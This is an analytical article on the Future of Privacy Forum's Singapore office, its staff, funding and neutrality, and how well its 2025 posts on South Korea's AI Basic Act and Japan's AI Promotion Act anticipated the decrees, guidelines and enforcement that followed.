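# The Future of Privacy Forum's Asia-Pacific office and its analyses of South Korean and Japanese AI law

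## The office, its staff and its publications since 2021

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a US non-profit organisation that studies data protection and emerging technology. Its Asia-Pacific office (FPF APAC) is based in Singapore. In 2025 the office published free English-language analyses of South Korea's and Japan's new AI laws, with tables comparing both laws to European Union law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) calls the "AI Framework Act", dates from 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. FPF considers it the first comprehensive AI law in the Asia-Pacific region. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It sets national AI policy and carries no penalties. The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by risk and imposes fines for violations.

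South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework act. It sets out purposes, categories and duties, and deliberately leaves many details to a presidential decree, which the government can issue and amend without a new bill in the National Assembly. For instance, the act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, but the Enforcement Decree defines which companies count as large. An analyst writing after the act but before the decree can therefore describe a duty correctly and still be unable to tell a given company whether it applies.

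### Why FPF opened in Singapore

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008 to "advance the responsible use of data while respecting individual privacy", as he recalled in FPF's *A Conversation with Christopher Wolf, Founder of FPF*. It began with two people. By its tenth anniversary it had nearly 30 employees and 170 member companies, according to the IAPP (2019), the professional association for people who work in privacy. It now has more than 230 member companies.

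The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) opened its Singapore office in August 2021. In *FPF Launches Asia-Pacific Region Office*, chief executive Jules Polonetsky explained the timing by pointing out that India and China were introducing general privacy laws, while Singapore, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand had recently updated theirs. Clarisse Girot, the office's first director, said in a launch interview with FPF that privacy laws in the region differed so much that companies struggled to comply across borders, individuals had gaps in their protection, and regulators found it hard to cooperate. She saw no existing forum that was informal, neutral and expert enough to help, and wanted the office to serve as a "universal adapter".

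Much of the office's work since then has been bringing people together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Asia-Pacific Team* lists regular contact with networks of privacy regulators, contributions to G20, APEC and ASEAN working groups, and tracking new laws. In July 2025 the office and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a workshop on generative AI for about 200 industry representatives (Ang and Akash, *FPF at PDP Week 2025*, 2025). A year later FPF held a closed-door roundtable for data protection authorities, which the programme describes as a joint workshop with the US State Department (Future of Privacy Forum, *Singapore Data Festival 2026*, 2026).

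### Who writes the analyses

Girot came from the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), a Singapore think tank where she had led a project on cross-border data transfers in 14 jurisdictions. Before that, she advised the president of the French data protection authority. She left in the summer of 2022; a column in the IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 12 Aug. 2022* (2022) describes colleagues saying goodbye to the "outgoing" managing director.

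Her successor, Josh Lee Kok Thong, still runs the office. Girot had worked with him when he was in the Singapore government, and she put him in touch with FPF, he said in FPF's *Meet Josh Lee Kok Thong, FPF Asia Pacific's Managing Director*. He had spent three years at Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, where he helped draft the Model AI Governance Framework, the country's voluntary guidance for companies, according to FPF's *FPF Announces new APAC Director* (2022). His FPF profile, *Josh Lee Kok Thong*, credits him more broadly with managing Singapore's AI governance policies. He also leads FPF's India team.

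Dominic Paulger, the deputy director, has written or co-written most of the office's longer studies, including the 2025 post on Japan. He was Girot's research assistant at ABLI and then worked on the public policy team at Amazon Web Services, where he "developed strategic advocacy positions and materials to educate policymakers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's page about him. He was still deputy director in July 2026.

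Sakshi Shivhare, an Indian-qualified lawyer, worked as a policy associate and wrote on Malaysia and Vietnam. She appeared on FPF's staff list in late 2025, but its page about her now describes her role in the past tense. Bilal Mohamed, policy manager for India, joined Lee and Paulger at the July 2026 events.

Students and interns do some of the drafting. Two interns, Darren Ang Wei Cheng and James Jerin Akash, wrote the account of the July 2025 events, and two others wrote its successor, *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* (Koek and Curatella, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum also credited a law student, Elizabeth Santhosh, as Paulger's co-author on a more substantial work, a 2022 report on Australian consent law.

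The office can also call on senior fellows, who are outside experts attached to FPF. The important one for Korean law is Haksoo Ko, a law professor at Seoul National University who chaired South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) from 2022 to 2025, according to FPF's *Haksoo Ko*. In July 2026 he moderated FPF's panel of regulators on agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps on their own). Another fellow, Yeong Zee Kin, led the development of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and now heads the Singapore Academy of Law, ABLI's parent body. These connections give the office good access to regulators and first-hand knowledge of how they work, but they also mean that its staff and fellows sometimes write about policies they or their colleagues made.

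### From consent to generative AI

The office started with data protection. Its first large project examined when a company must get people's consent before using their data and when it may rely on another legal ground. FPF and ABLI agreed to work together in 2021 (FPF's pages give both July and September) and published a report on each of 14 jurisdictions, followed by a comparative study. FPF later updated the findings in an issue brief on consent "in the Age of AI". A survey of rules on cross-border data transfers came out in 2023.

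AI became central to the office's publications in May 2024 with *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024), a study of Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The project had begun in April 2023. Paulger summarised and compared each government's guidelines, bills and enforcement decisions, then mapped the older laws that already applied to generative AI. He also drew on two roundtables with regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups, the first co-organised by Singapore's regulator in July 2023 and the second held online that October. Both followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it, so readers cannot tell whether a point came from a regulator or a company. Lee, one of the study's reviewers, had helped to draft the Singapore framework it covers.

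Paulger limited the study to private companies and to rules that apply across industries, so he left out public bodies and sectors with their own regulation, such as health care and finance. He also left out intellectual property, competition and labour. His longest discussion of binding law concerns personal data, including whether a developer may train a model on data scraped from the web or reuse what people type into a chatbot.

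In the launch announcement, the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024), the headline finding was "five areas of consensus". The report itself attaches the number five to risks that policymakers in all five countries had identified:

- factual inaccuracies in what the systems produce;
- lack of transparency, including about training data and about whether content comes from a machine;
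- inappropriate use of personal data, above all data scraped from the internet;
- malicious use, such as fraud, malware and disinformation;
- biased or discriminatory output.

A company can learn little about its legal duties from this agreement on risks such as disinformation, because China had addressed them with binding regulations, while Japan and Singapore had used voluntary guidance. Paulger also found some agreement on remedies, since all five sets of frameworks recommended labelling AI-generated content and making it traceable. But he acknowledged that the recommended measures varied in nature.

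By his account, Japan had focused on international cooperation, chiefly through its 2023 G7 presidency. At home it relied on voluntary guidance led by the economy ministry, and its data protection authority had issued a short notice on chatbot use. He singled out the April 2024 draft Guidelines for AI Business Operators for separating the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users more clearly than most.

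Paulger described South Korea as following a "hybrid course". The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) was preparing a comprehensive AI law while the PIPC issued guidance under existing privacy law and took action against OpenAI. None of the other four countries was working on a general AI statute, though he noted that the South Korean bill then before the National Assembly did not specifically address generative AI. He was right to treat South Korea as the exception, and the act followed eight months later. His view of Japan is harder to judge, because he had placed it among the countries that preferred voluntary norms, but a year later it had an AI statute, although one without penalties.

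FPF also hosts a file of the report named as a 2025 update, which could mislead readers looking for coverage of either new law. The cover is still dated May 2024. The executive summary matches the 2024 release except for a footnote, and the main text still describes the Korean bill as not enacted. The section on Korean AI policy lists nothing later than August 2023, and the section on Japanese AI policy lists nothing later than April 2024. The date of the PIPC's decision on OpenAI is also still inconsistent, with July 2023 in the table of contents and March 2023 in the body. For South Korea and Japan, the document is now useful mainly as a record of policy before the two laws.

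The posts on the Korean and Japanese acts came in 2025, followed by an issue brief on two new Vietnamese laws, one on personal data and one on data generally. Vietnam also completes its statutes by decree, and the Future of Privacy Forum updated the brief to cover Decree 356/2025 after the government issued it on 31 December 2025. In July 2026 the office returned to data transfers with a comparison of 14 jurisdictions. Koek and Curatella summarised its main finding as a "growing duality", in which governments were converging on shared safeguards while some added rules to keep data within their borders.

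### Neutrality, money and members

FPF promises "strict neutrality" from its Asia-Pacific office toward the parties involved, countries and models of regulation. FPF also states that it "does not engage in lobbying and does not represent or defend the interests" of its members. The commitment not to lobby is stricter than US law requires, since 501(c)(3) charities such as FPF may lobby within limits. Lee has described the office's stance as a "centrist position" that focuses on what is "objectively important" rather than on what looks good or bad.

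Companies nevertheless provide much of the funding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) list of membership levels, start-ups and non-profits pay $15,000, a seat on the advisory board costs $35,000, and the top level starts at $100,000. Top-level members can consult FPF staff on their internal programmes and products. They also belong to every regional council, including the one for Asia-Pacific, a group of companies whose members, according to FPF, "advise on the activities of the office". Events bring in smaller sums. The *FPF 2025 Sponsorship Prospectus* (2025) offered sponsorship of a coffee break for $3,500 and overall sponsorship of a forum for $12,000.

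The Future of Privacy Forum's advisory board includes people from Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and TikTok, and from Samsung, Hyundai, Hitachi and Sony. Some of these companies have a direct interest in how South Korea and Japan regulate AI. The board also includes many academics, as well as people from civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Consumers League. FPF says all members serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions.

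Rajah & Tann, one of Singapore's largest law firms, has supported the office from the start. FPF calls the link an "ad hoc administrative arrangement", but the firm's announcement described a closer relationship. The firm agreed to host the office and, as part of the same agreement, appointed Girot as an adviser to its technology team, at a time when its data privacy practice was growing fast (Rajah & Tann, 2021). In July 2026, FPF held a lunch for privacy executives in the firm's boardroom. Law firms sell advice on the same statutes that FPF explains for free, so they gain from the contact even if they have no part in drafting its analyses.

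Critics of FPF and other privacy think tanks object that large technology companies help fund them while lobbying on privacy bills themselves, and that the public then mistakes the think tanks for independent observers. FPF responds that it offers "independent and objective analysis" and brings in academics and advocates as well as industry. Edward Britan of Salesforce wrote in a testimonial on FPF's membership page that industry and advocates sometimes both criticize FPF for the same position. This is some evidence of balance, although it comes from an FPF member.

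None of this shows that a member has altered an analysis. Members would more plausibly influence what the office treats as a problem. The office's stated mission includes "convergence" and "interoperability" between national laws, and Paulger's first recommendation to policymakers in 2024 was to counter fragmentation. Companies that operate in many countries want the same thing, because each additional set of rules costs them money. Girot's argument that fragmented laws also leave individuals unprotected is a fair reply. But a government may have good reasons to regulate differently from its neighbours, and an office committed to convergence is not quite neutral on whether it should.

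FPF lets anyone share and adapt its public reports with attribution, and its posts on South Korea and Japan are free to read. Paying members also get a portal with members-only resources, exclusive briefings and a monthly call on new developments. FPF's recruitment brochure, *FPF Membership* (2023), offered "compliance-focused legislative tracking and analysis" to help companies move their products forward. The practical advice that a compliance officer most wants may therefore be available only to paying members, so outsiders cannot compare it with the public posts.

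## The 2025 analysis of South Korea's AI law and what the law became

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* is a blog post that explains the AI Basic Act for companies, mostly article by article. The text is undated, but FPF probably published it between April and July 2025. It mentions a privacy amendment that took effect on 1 April and a conference planned for September, and FPF's blog lists it below Ang and Akash's account of the July events. The authors do not name themselves in the text, but they thank Lee, Paulger and Vincenzo Tiani for contributions, which suggests somebody else did most of the drafting.

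FPF worked from an English machine translation of the act and warned readers that it might contain inaccuracies. In places FPF was clearly guessing at the meaning. The act requires companies to "review in advance" whether their AI is high-impact, and FPF added that this "presumably" meant before release. The Korean lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) confirms this reading in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, writing that the review must come before a company offers the product.

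The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, after a subcommittee merged 20 bills. Much of the act concerns support for industry, such as help with data centres and training data. Korean lawmakers estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of it is about promoting the industry, according to Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. FPF's post is mostly about the duties on companies, which make up the smaller part of the act.

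### A loan-screening company under the act

Suppose a company in Singapore with no office in South Korea builds software that scores loan applicants and sells it to banks in Seoul.

Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in South Korea, so the act covers the company. FPF went further and advised companies to check whether they "indirectly impact" the market, even if they sell nothing there. FPF's summary of Article 4 does not contain the word "indirectly", so this looks like FPF's interpretation rather than the statute's wording. The difference does not affect the loan company, because it sells there directly.

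Under Article 33 it must then work out whether its software is high-impact AI. FPF's explanation of the category mentions energy, health care, nuclear operations, biometric analysis, public decisions and education. It leaves out hiring and lending, which are both in the statutory list reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper. FPF offered its list only as examples, so it said nothing false, but a lender relying on that passage could easily conclude that the law's stricter rules don't cover lending.

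According to Lee Keun-woo, MSIT's guidelines treat AI as high-impact only if it operates in a listed area and its effect is serious, so lending software does not qualify automatically. Companies have to consider how far a risk extends, how often it arises, what happens when the system malfunctions and how much a person really intervenes. Lee contrasts a tool that corrects spelling in job applications with one that ranks the applicants. By the same logic, software that scores borrowers is probably high-impact if loan officers simply copy its scores, even when an officer signs each decision. The company should record its reasoning whatever it concludes, since otherwise it cannot prove that it carried out the review. In doubtful cases it can ask MSIT for a ruling, but waiting for the answer could delay a launch.

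If the software is high-impact, Article 31 requires the company to tell users in advance that the product uses AI. It also requires providers of generative AI to label their systems' output, with a clearer notice for realistic images, sound or video. A credit score is not generative output, but if the company added a chatbot to explain refusals to applicants, it would have to label the chatbot's answers.

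Article 34 imposes the heaviest duties. A company it covers must run a risk management plan, protect users, keep people in charge of the system and store documents that prove all this. It must also have a way to explain results, within technical limits, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data. Seungmin Helen Lee writes that the Enforcement Decree also requires companies to post their risk and user protection measures on their websites, with contact details for the people supervising the system. DLA Piper also points to Article 3, which lets people affected by an AI system ask for an explanation of its results where that is technically and reasonably possible.

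Under Article 35, the company "shall endeavor" to assess how its product affects fundamental rights. FPF inferred from this wording that the assessment is not mandatory. It also noted an incentive to do one: government agencies must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed. FPF considered this use of public procurement fairly novel, though it does little for a company that sells only to private banks.

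Two further duties depend on the size of the model or company. Article 32 requires operators of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to MSIT. A credit-scoring model is unlikely to come near the threshold. Article 36 requires larger foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, who submits safety results to MSIT and handles requests for rulings on high-impact AI.

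Article 40 lets MSIT investigate suspected breaches, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a breach. Article 43 caps fines at KRW 30 million, about $20,000. FPF correctly listed three grounds for a fine: failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying an MSIT order. The loan company therefore risks an immediate fine if it hides its use of AI, but MSIT can fine it for having no risk management plan only if it disobeys an order to make one. Neither FPF nor DLA Piper lists a fine for skipping the Article 33 review, but a company that skips it may breach the notice duty without realising.

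FPF's summary of the law does not match its own account of these articles. A list of key features near the top of the post wrongly says that the act leaves most AI providers unregulated, including everyone whose systems fall outside the high-impact category. The next item in the list says that providers of generative AI must label content. An ordinary image generator is not high-impact, but its provider still has to label its output. Providers of sufficiently large models have safety duties whatever the models are used for, and the Article 33 review applies even to companies whose AI turns out not to be high-impact. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three regulatory tracks, with transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems. FPF's later statement that most operators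 have "minimal" obligations is much closer to the law.

### What the Enforcement Decree settled

FPF expected the decree to set the computing threshold, the revenue and user figures for domestic representatives, and the detailed criteria for high-impact AI. MSIT missed its June 2025 target for a draft and released one on 8 September. It consulted the public from 12 November to 22 December, and the president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Companies got the final text one day before they had to follow it, but MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government had announced it would keep the decree largely as drafted.

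The computing threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, counted over all of a model's training. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the threshold. Several accounts wrongly give it as operations per second, including *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece by Seungmin Helen Lee and Min that the IAPP published. The mistake arises because the abbreviation FLOPS is also used for hardware speed. If the threshold were a speed, the rule would apply to nobody, because it would require a computer 100 million times faster than the one in this example.

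The duty applies only if a system meets the computing-power threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. FPF had anticipated a numerical threshold but not the other two conditions. No model in South Korea or abroad met the standard in September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported, but the government expected some to meet it soon.

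For domestic representatives the decree gives precise figures. A foreign company without an address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

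The duty can also apply after MSIT has fined a company for ignoring an order. Min argued that only the largest technology companies would meet the thresholds. That is true of the first and third, but the loan-screening company could meet the second with a few large banking contracts.

The criteria for high-impact AI remain the least settled of the three. The decree directs MSIT to consider how widely a system is used, how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, and the nature of its application. In the September 2025 draft, MSIT added no new areas to the statutory list, which Min took as a sign of reluctance to regulate. Guidelines issued in January 2026 gave more detail, but they only interpret the law and MSIT can change them. The Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported that by September the government was already revising the guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming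 to finish in January 2027 and by the middle of that year at the latest. Two years after the act passed, companies will probably still lack the clarity that FPF expected from the decree.

FPF had also wondered whether the decree would separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build services on other people's AI, and the draft partly did so. According to Min, a company using a developer's system need not take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. The Singapore company's paperwork is therefore useful to the bank in Seoul, and Lee Keun-woo advises buyers to secure a contractual right to such documents.

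It is less clear when a company that only uses AI has any duties. Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that summarising internal documents with AI does not by itself make a company an AI business operator, whereas offering customers an AI chatbot does. A bank that uses AI internally to score applicants falls somewhere between these cases. Park (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that the main business federation asked for 19 changes to the law in October 2026, complaining that AI for internal use faced the same rules as AI for customers. The following month, a lawyer at a Seoul event still found it uncertain who bore which duties, according to Kim (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*.

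Labelling has caused the most questions. Cho (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. Under the guidelines, a logo or pop-up may be enough for content that stays inside a service, but content that users can download or share needs clearer identification. FPF had explained the duty accurately and left the technical details to the decree. Eight months after the act took effect, companies had those details but were still asking MSIT how to comply.

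### Suspended fines and further amendments

MSIT is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026. The International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The legal duties still apply in the meantime, as Lee Keun-woo warns companies. MSIT appears not to have fined any company or announced an investigation under the act by early December 2026. FPF called the act's enforcement "moderate" when it compared the fines with those elsewhere, but enforcement has been weaker than that in the first year because even the small fines have been largely unavailable.

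On 31 December 2025, before the act took effect, the National Assembly amended it with Law No. 21311. The amendment renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee and widened its membership and mandate. It also defined "training data", allowed universities and companies to set up AI research institutes with MSIT's approval, and strengthened protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments. Min saw a shift from oversight to economic growth in the government's plan to rename the committee. The change was less abrupt than this suggests, because a committee with the new name had been working under separate regulations since September 2025, and the decree continued it. FPF's post uses the old name, including where it explains that the committee may add to the duties in Article 34.

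Further provisions took effect on 21 July 2026. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that public bodies must now consider AI products and services first when they buy, and that the state must support people who have difficulty using AI. The government amended the decree to match and created a confirmation scheme for AI products in public procurement. Lee Kwang-wook distinguishes this scheme from MSIT's rulings on high-impact AI, and a company that wants both must apply for each separately.

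The law may change further. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn, 2026). One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security, and another would make operators limit in advance what AI agents may do. A third would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. By contrast, one bill would loosen the labelling rules by exempting simple edits such as colour correction. All nine were still pending in August.

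### MSIT, the PIPC and other regulators

FPF's most ambitious prediction was that South Korea would have two AI regulators in parallel. MSIT would be the official regulator under the AI Basic Act, while the PIPC would in practice regulate AI that involved personal data. FPF observed that the act did not appear to acknowledge the PIPC's role, and expected that companies would have to satisfy both regulators.

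This partly described what the PIPC was already doing. In February 2025 it had announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy concerns. FPF also described a bill that would let companies reuse personal data to develop AI if the PIPC confirmed that they met certain conditions, which would give the commission even more influence over developers.

Later events support the prediction. On 6 August 2025 the PIPC released guidelines on personal data in generative AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission released guidelines for personal information processing*). They explain how developers can rely on the "legitimate interests" ground in privacy law to train models lawfully on publicly available data (RegTech Analyst, *South Korea issues AI privacy guidelines*). Although they are formally guidance, the law firm Baker McKenzie considers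 them, in effect, the standard that the PIPC will enforce. A month later the PIPC added AI criteria to the privacy assessments that public institutions carry out, including a check on the legal basis for using data (MLex, *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions*, 2025).

MSIT's rules determine whether the loan-screening company needs a risk management plan and human oversight, but the company must also follow the PIPC's rules on whether it may train the model on borrowers' records and what rights applicants have when software makes a decision about them. It could comply with one set of rules and still break the other. Chung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, see this as a division of labour, because the AI Basic Act relies on existing privacy law for personal information. On their reading, the act's omission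 of the PIPC is less of an oversight than FPF suggested, but companies still have to deal with two authorities.

Min goes further than FPF, arguing that the suspended fines and narrow thresholds leave the AI Basic Act with almost no substance, and that only privacy law and its stronger regulator can provide meaningful oversight. He is persuasive about the first year, when MSIT has mostly suspended its sanctions. But his conclusion is too broad, because privacy law applies to personal data and cannot replace a duty to label synthetic video or to manage the risks of a very large model. Min was also writing about the September 2025 draft, before MSIT had set the length of the grace period.

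The PIPC's methods have also been gentler than Min's argument implies. In *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, a guest post for FPF, Ko describes the commission he used to chair as trying to reduce uncertainty before a product launches. In a "prior adequacy review", a company proposes safeguards and the PIPC tells it whether they satisfy the law. More than a dozen businesses have used the procedure, including Meta for a service that detects fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces. In November 2025 the PIPC introduced "no action letters", in which it promises not to take enforcement action under stated conditions, and issued the first that December. Its early 2024 review of language models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Naver ended with several minor recommendations.

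Ko has an obvious interest in presenting this record favourably, but his examples are good evidence for FPF's claim that the PIPC regulates AI in practice, since several predate the AI Basic Act and none depends on it. They are weaker evidence of how the two regulators' roles relate, because Ko discusses neither the act nor MSIT.

FPF's description of two regulators is also too simple. DLA Piper expects the communications and competition authorities to keep handling AI in their own fields, and sees no single primary supervisor under the act. In November 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised ministries a common direction, centred on the AI Basic Act, for writing and amending their laws (Cho, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). That could make the rules more consistent, but it would not merge the regulators.

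FPF appears to have published no further public analysis of the act. At the July 2025 workshop in Singapore, Lee compared South Korea's legislation with that of other countries, and Ang and Akash summarised his talk in a few lines. The free post still describes the computing threshold, the representative thresholds and the high-impact criteria as questions for a future decree.

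## The 2025 analysis of Japan's AI law and what followed

Paulger wrote the Future of Privacy Forum's blog post *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, with help on the first draft from two interns, Ang and Akash. FPF probably published the undated post in summer 2025. It describes most of the act as in force since 4 June. The chapters on the national AI plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters took effect on 1 September. The post develops an earlier analysis of the bill that only FPF members can read. FPF appears to have published no public update on the law since.

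As with South Korea's law, FPF relied on an English machine translation. The Japanese title in the post belongs to an outline of the bill, so FPF may have worked partly from that outline instead of the final act. The government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), dates from 22 August 2025, which was probably too late for FPF to use. Most of FPF's description agrees with it, but FPF misread the main duty on companies.

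### A law that mainly directs the government

FPF calls the act a "fundamental law", a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and national policy and leaves detailed rules for later. The act gives roles to the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. The national government has by far the most to do. It must support research, share computing power and data, write guidelines, train people and study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights.

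The act defines "AI-related technologies" as technologies that substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the systems that use them. FPF rightly considers this broad. The Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), notes explaining the bill to the government's legal vetting office, lists as examples chips that speed up training and watermarks for AI-generated content. Such a broad definition would be a serious problem in a law that imposed heavy duties on companies, but it matters little in one that mostly sets out what ministries should promote.

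FPF lists five principles from Article 3:

- AI policy should fit with existing laws on science and the digital society;
- Japan should promote AI as a basis for its economy, with national security in mind;
- support should cover every stage from basic research to practical use;
- AI development and use should be transparent, to prevent misuse;
- Japan should take a leading role in international rules.

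An AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the Prime Minister and including every other minister, drafts a Basic AI Plan for the Cabinet to adopt. FPF expected the plan to provide the substance that the act lacked.

FPF describes the whole approach as "innovation-first", a response to Japan's low investment in AI and slow adoption of it. Other analysts broadly agree. In *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, Inoue and Kamata (2025) call the approach "layered, flexible and non-binding". Ichikawa (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, found that Japan's AI strategies had put less emphasis on ethics and governance than those of other countries.

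FPF saw the act as a significant move from voluntary guidelines to formal legislation, whereas the law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, did not consider it a major shift. White & Case's view was more accurate in 2025, because companies still got nearly all their practical instructions from voluntary guidelines.

The "innovation-first" label also leaves out part of the government's reasoning. In its notes on the bill, the Cabinet Office treated public distrust as one of the main reasons Japan used so little AI. It cited a 2024 survey in which about 80 per cent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had never used it were more worried. On this view, preventing misuse would help adoption, so the government had an economic reason to protect people.

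### The duty to cooperate

FPF says the act's only direct obligation on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. It describes this as a duty to endeavour, a common type of obligation in Japanese law to make reasonable efforts, with no sanction for failing to do so.

Article 7 gives businesses two duties. In the Japanese Law Translation text, they are to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, but they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The law uses the weaker wording on cooperation for research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8), but FPF applied it to businesses as well.

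The difference was deliberate, as the Cabinet Office explained in January 2025. It had written an explicit requirement for businesses because they connect research with the rest of society. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, correctly wrote that businesses' only obligation is to cooperate. White & Case overstated the obligation in the other direction, writing that companies must "comply with" any policies that government bodies create under the act.

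Later in the same post, FPF writes that the act imposes no direct obligations on private actors. This contradicts both FPF's earlier account and the statute. A company can't be fined for refusing to cooperate on any of these readings, but the mistake obscures one of the law's original aims. In December 2024 a government panel wanted legislation that would let the state ask AI companies in Japan and abroad for information when something went seriously wrong, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The duty to cooperate is the closest the act comes to providing that.

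### Could the government name companies?

FPF argued that the act's real force might come from "name and shame" enforcement. Citing Japanese news reports, it said the government would probably be able to name companies in cases of significant infringement. It added that reputational damage could be a powerful deterrent in Japan.

The statute contains no explicit power to publish a company's name. Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. It can then give guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures", which might cover naming a company publicly. An official outline of the act also mentions "announcement to business operators", but this more naturally means telling companies something than telling the public about them.

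Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* also interprets the act as allowing public disclosure of relevant information, so FPF's reading is defensible. FPF called the power likely, but in its next sentence it treated the "mechanism" as if it already existed. FPF gave no example of a company changing its behaviour because of the mechanism.

A case in January 2026 came close to what FPF had described. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated sexualised images of women and minors. Kaneko (2026) reported in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp for immediate improvements and received no response. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced this and threatened legal measures.

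Two days earlier, xAI had said it was restricting edits to images of real people. Britain and Canada were also investigating, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, so it is impossible to tell how much Japan's pressure contributed. Kaneko does not mention the AI Promotion Act. The case mainly shows that a minister can publicly criticise a company without relying on a special power to name companies.

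The evidence about Article 16 itself is clearer. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that the government had conducted investigations under the article and that some companies had not cooperated, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The group did not identify the companies or the investigations. The risk to their reputations was evidently not enough to make these companies cooperate.

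Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that members of the group had already concluded that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some areas. They also questioned whether Article 16 let the government request reports before harm occurred, since it refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed.

### The Basic AI Plan and the guidelines

The Headquarters held its first general meeting on 12 September 2025. On 19 December it published guidelines under Article 13, and the Cabinet approved the Basic AI Plan four days later. According to White & Case, the guidelines recommend that organisations match precautions to risk, involve the people affected, manage AI throughout its life and respond quickly as risks change. The guidelines are also addressed to overseas companies, but they remain recommendations.

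The plan has four policies: using AI more, developing it in Japan, leading on AI governance and adapting society to AI. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 allocated 502.7 billion yen to them, including 455.9 billion for development. The largest item was a 387.3 billion yen project for AI models that can control robots and other machines. Governance received 1.1 billion yen, about 0.2 per cent of the total. These figures support FPF's "innovation-first" description, although they exaggerate the difference in priority because writing rules costs much less than building models.

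The government must revise the plan at least once a year. On the day the guidelines came out, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version of the plan by summer 2026, with investment targets, institutional reforms and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). A draft followed in June. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines.

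FPF had expected the plan to bring "a wide range of possible initiatives", and it did. Most are spending programmes and tasks for the government, and the plan itself contains few new legal duties for companies.

### Personal data and AI training

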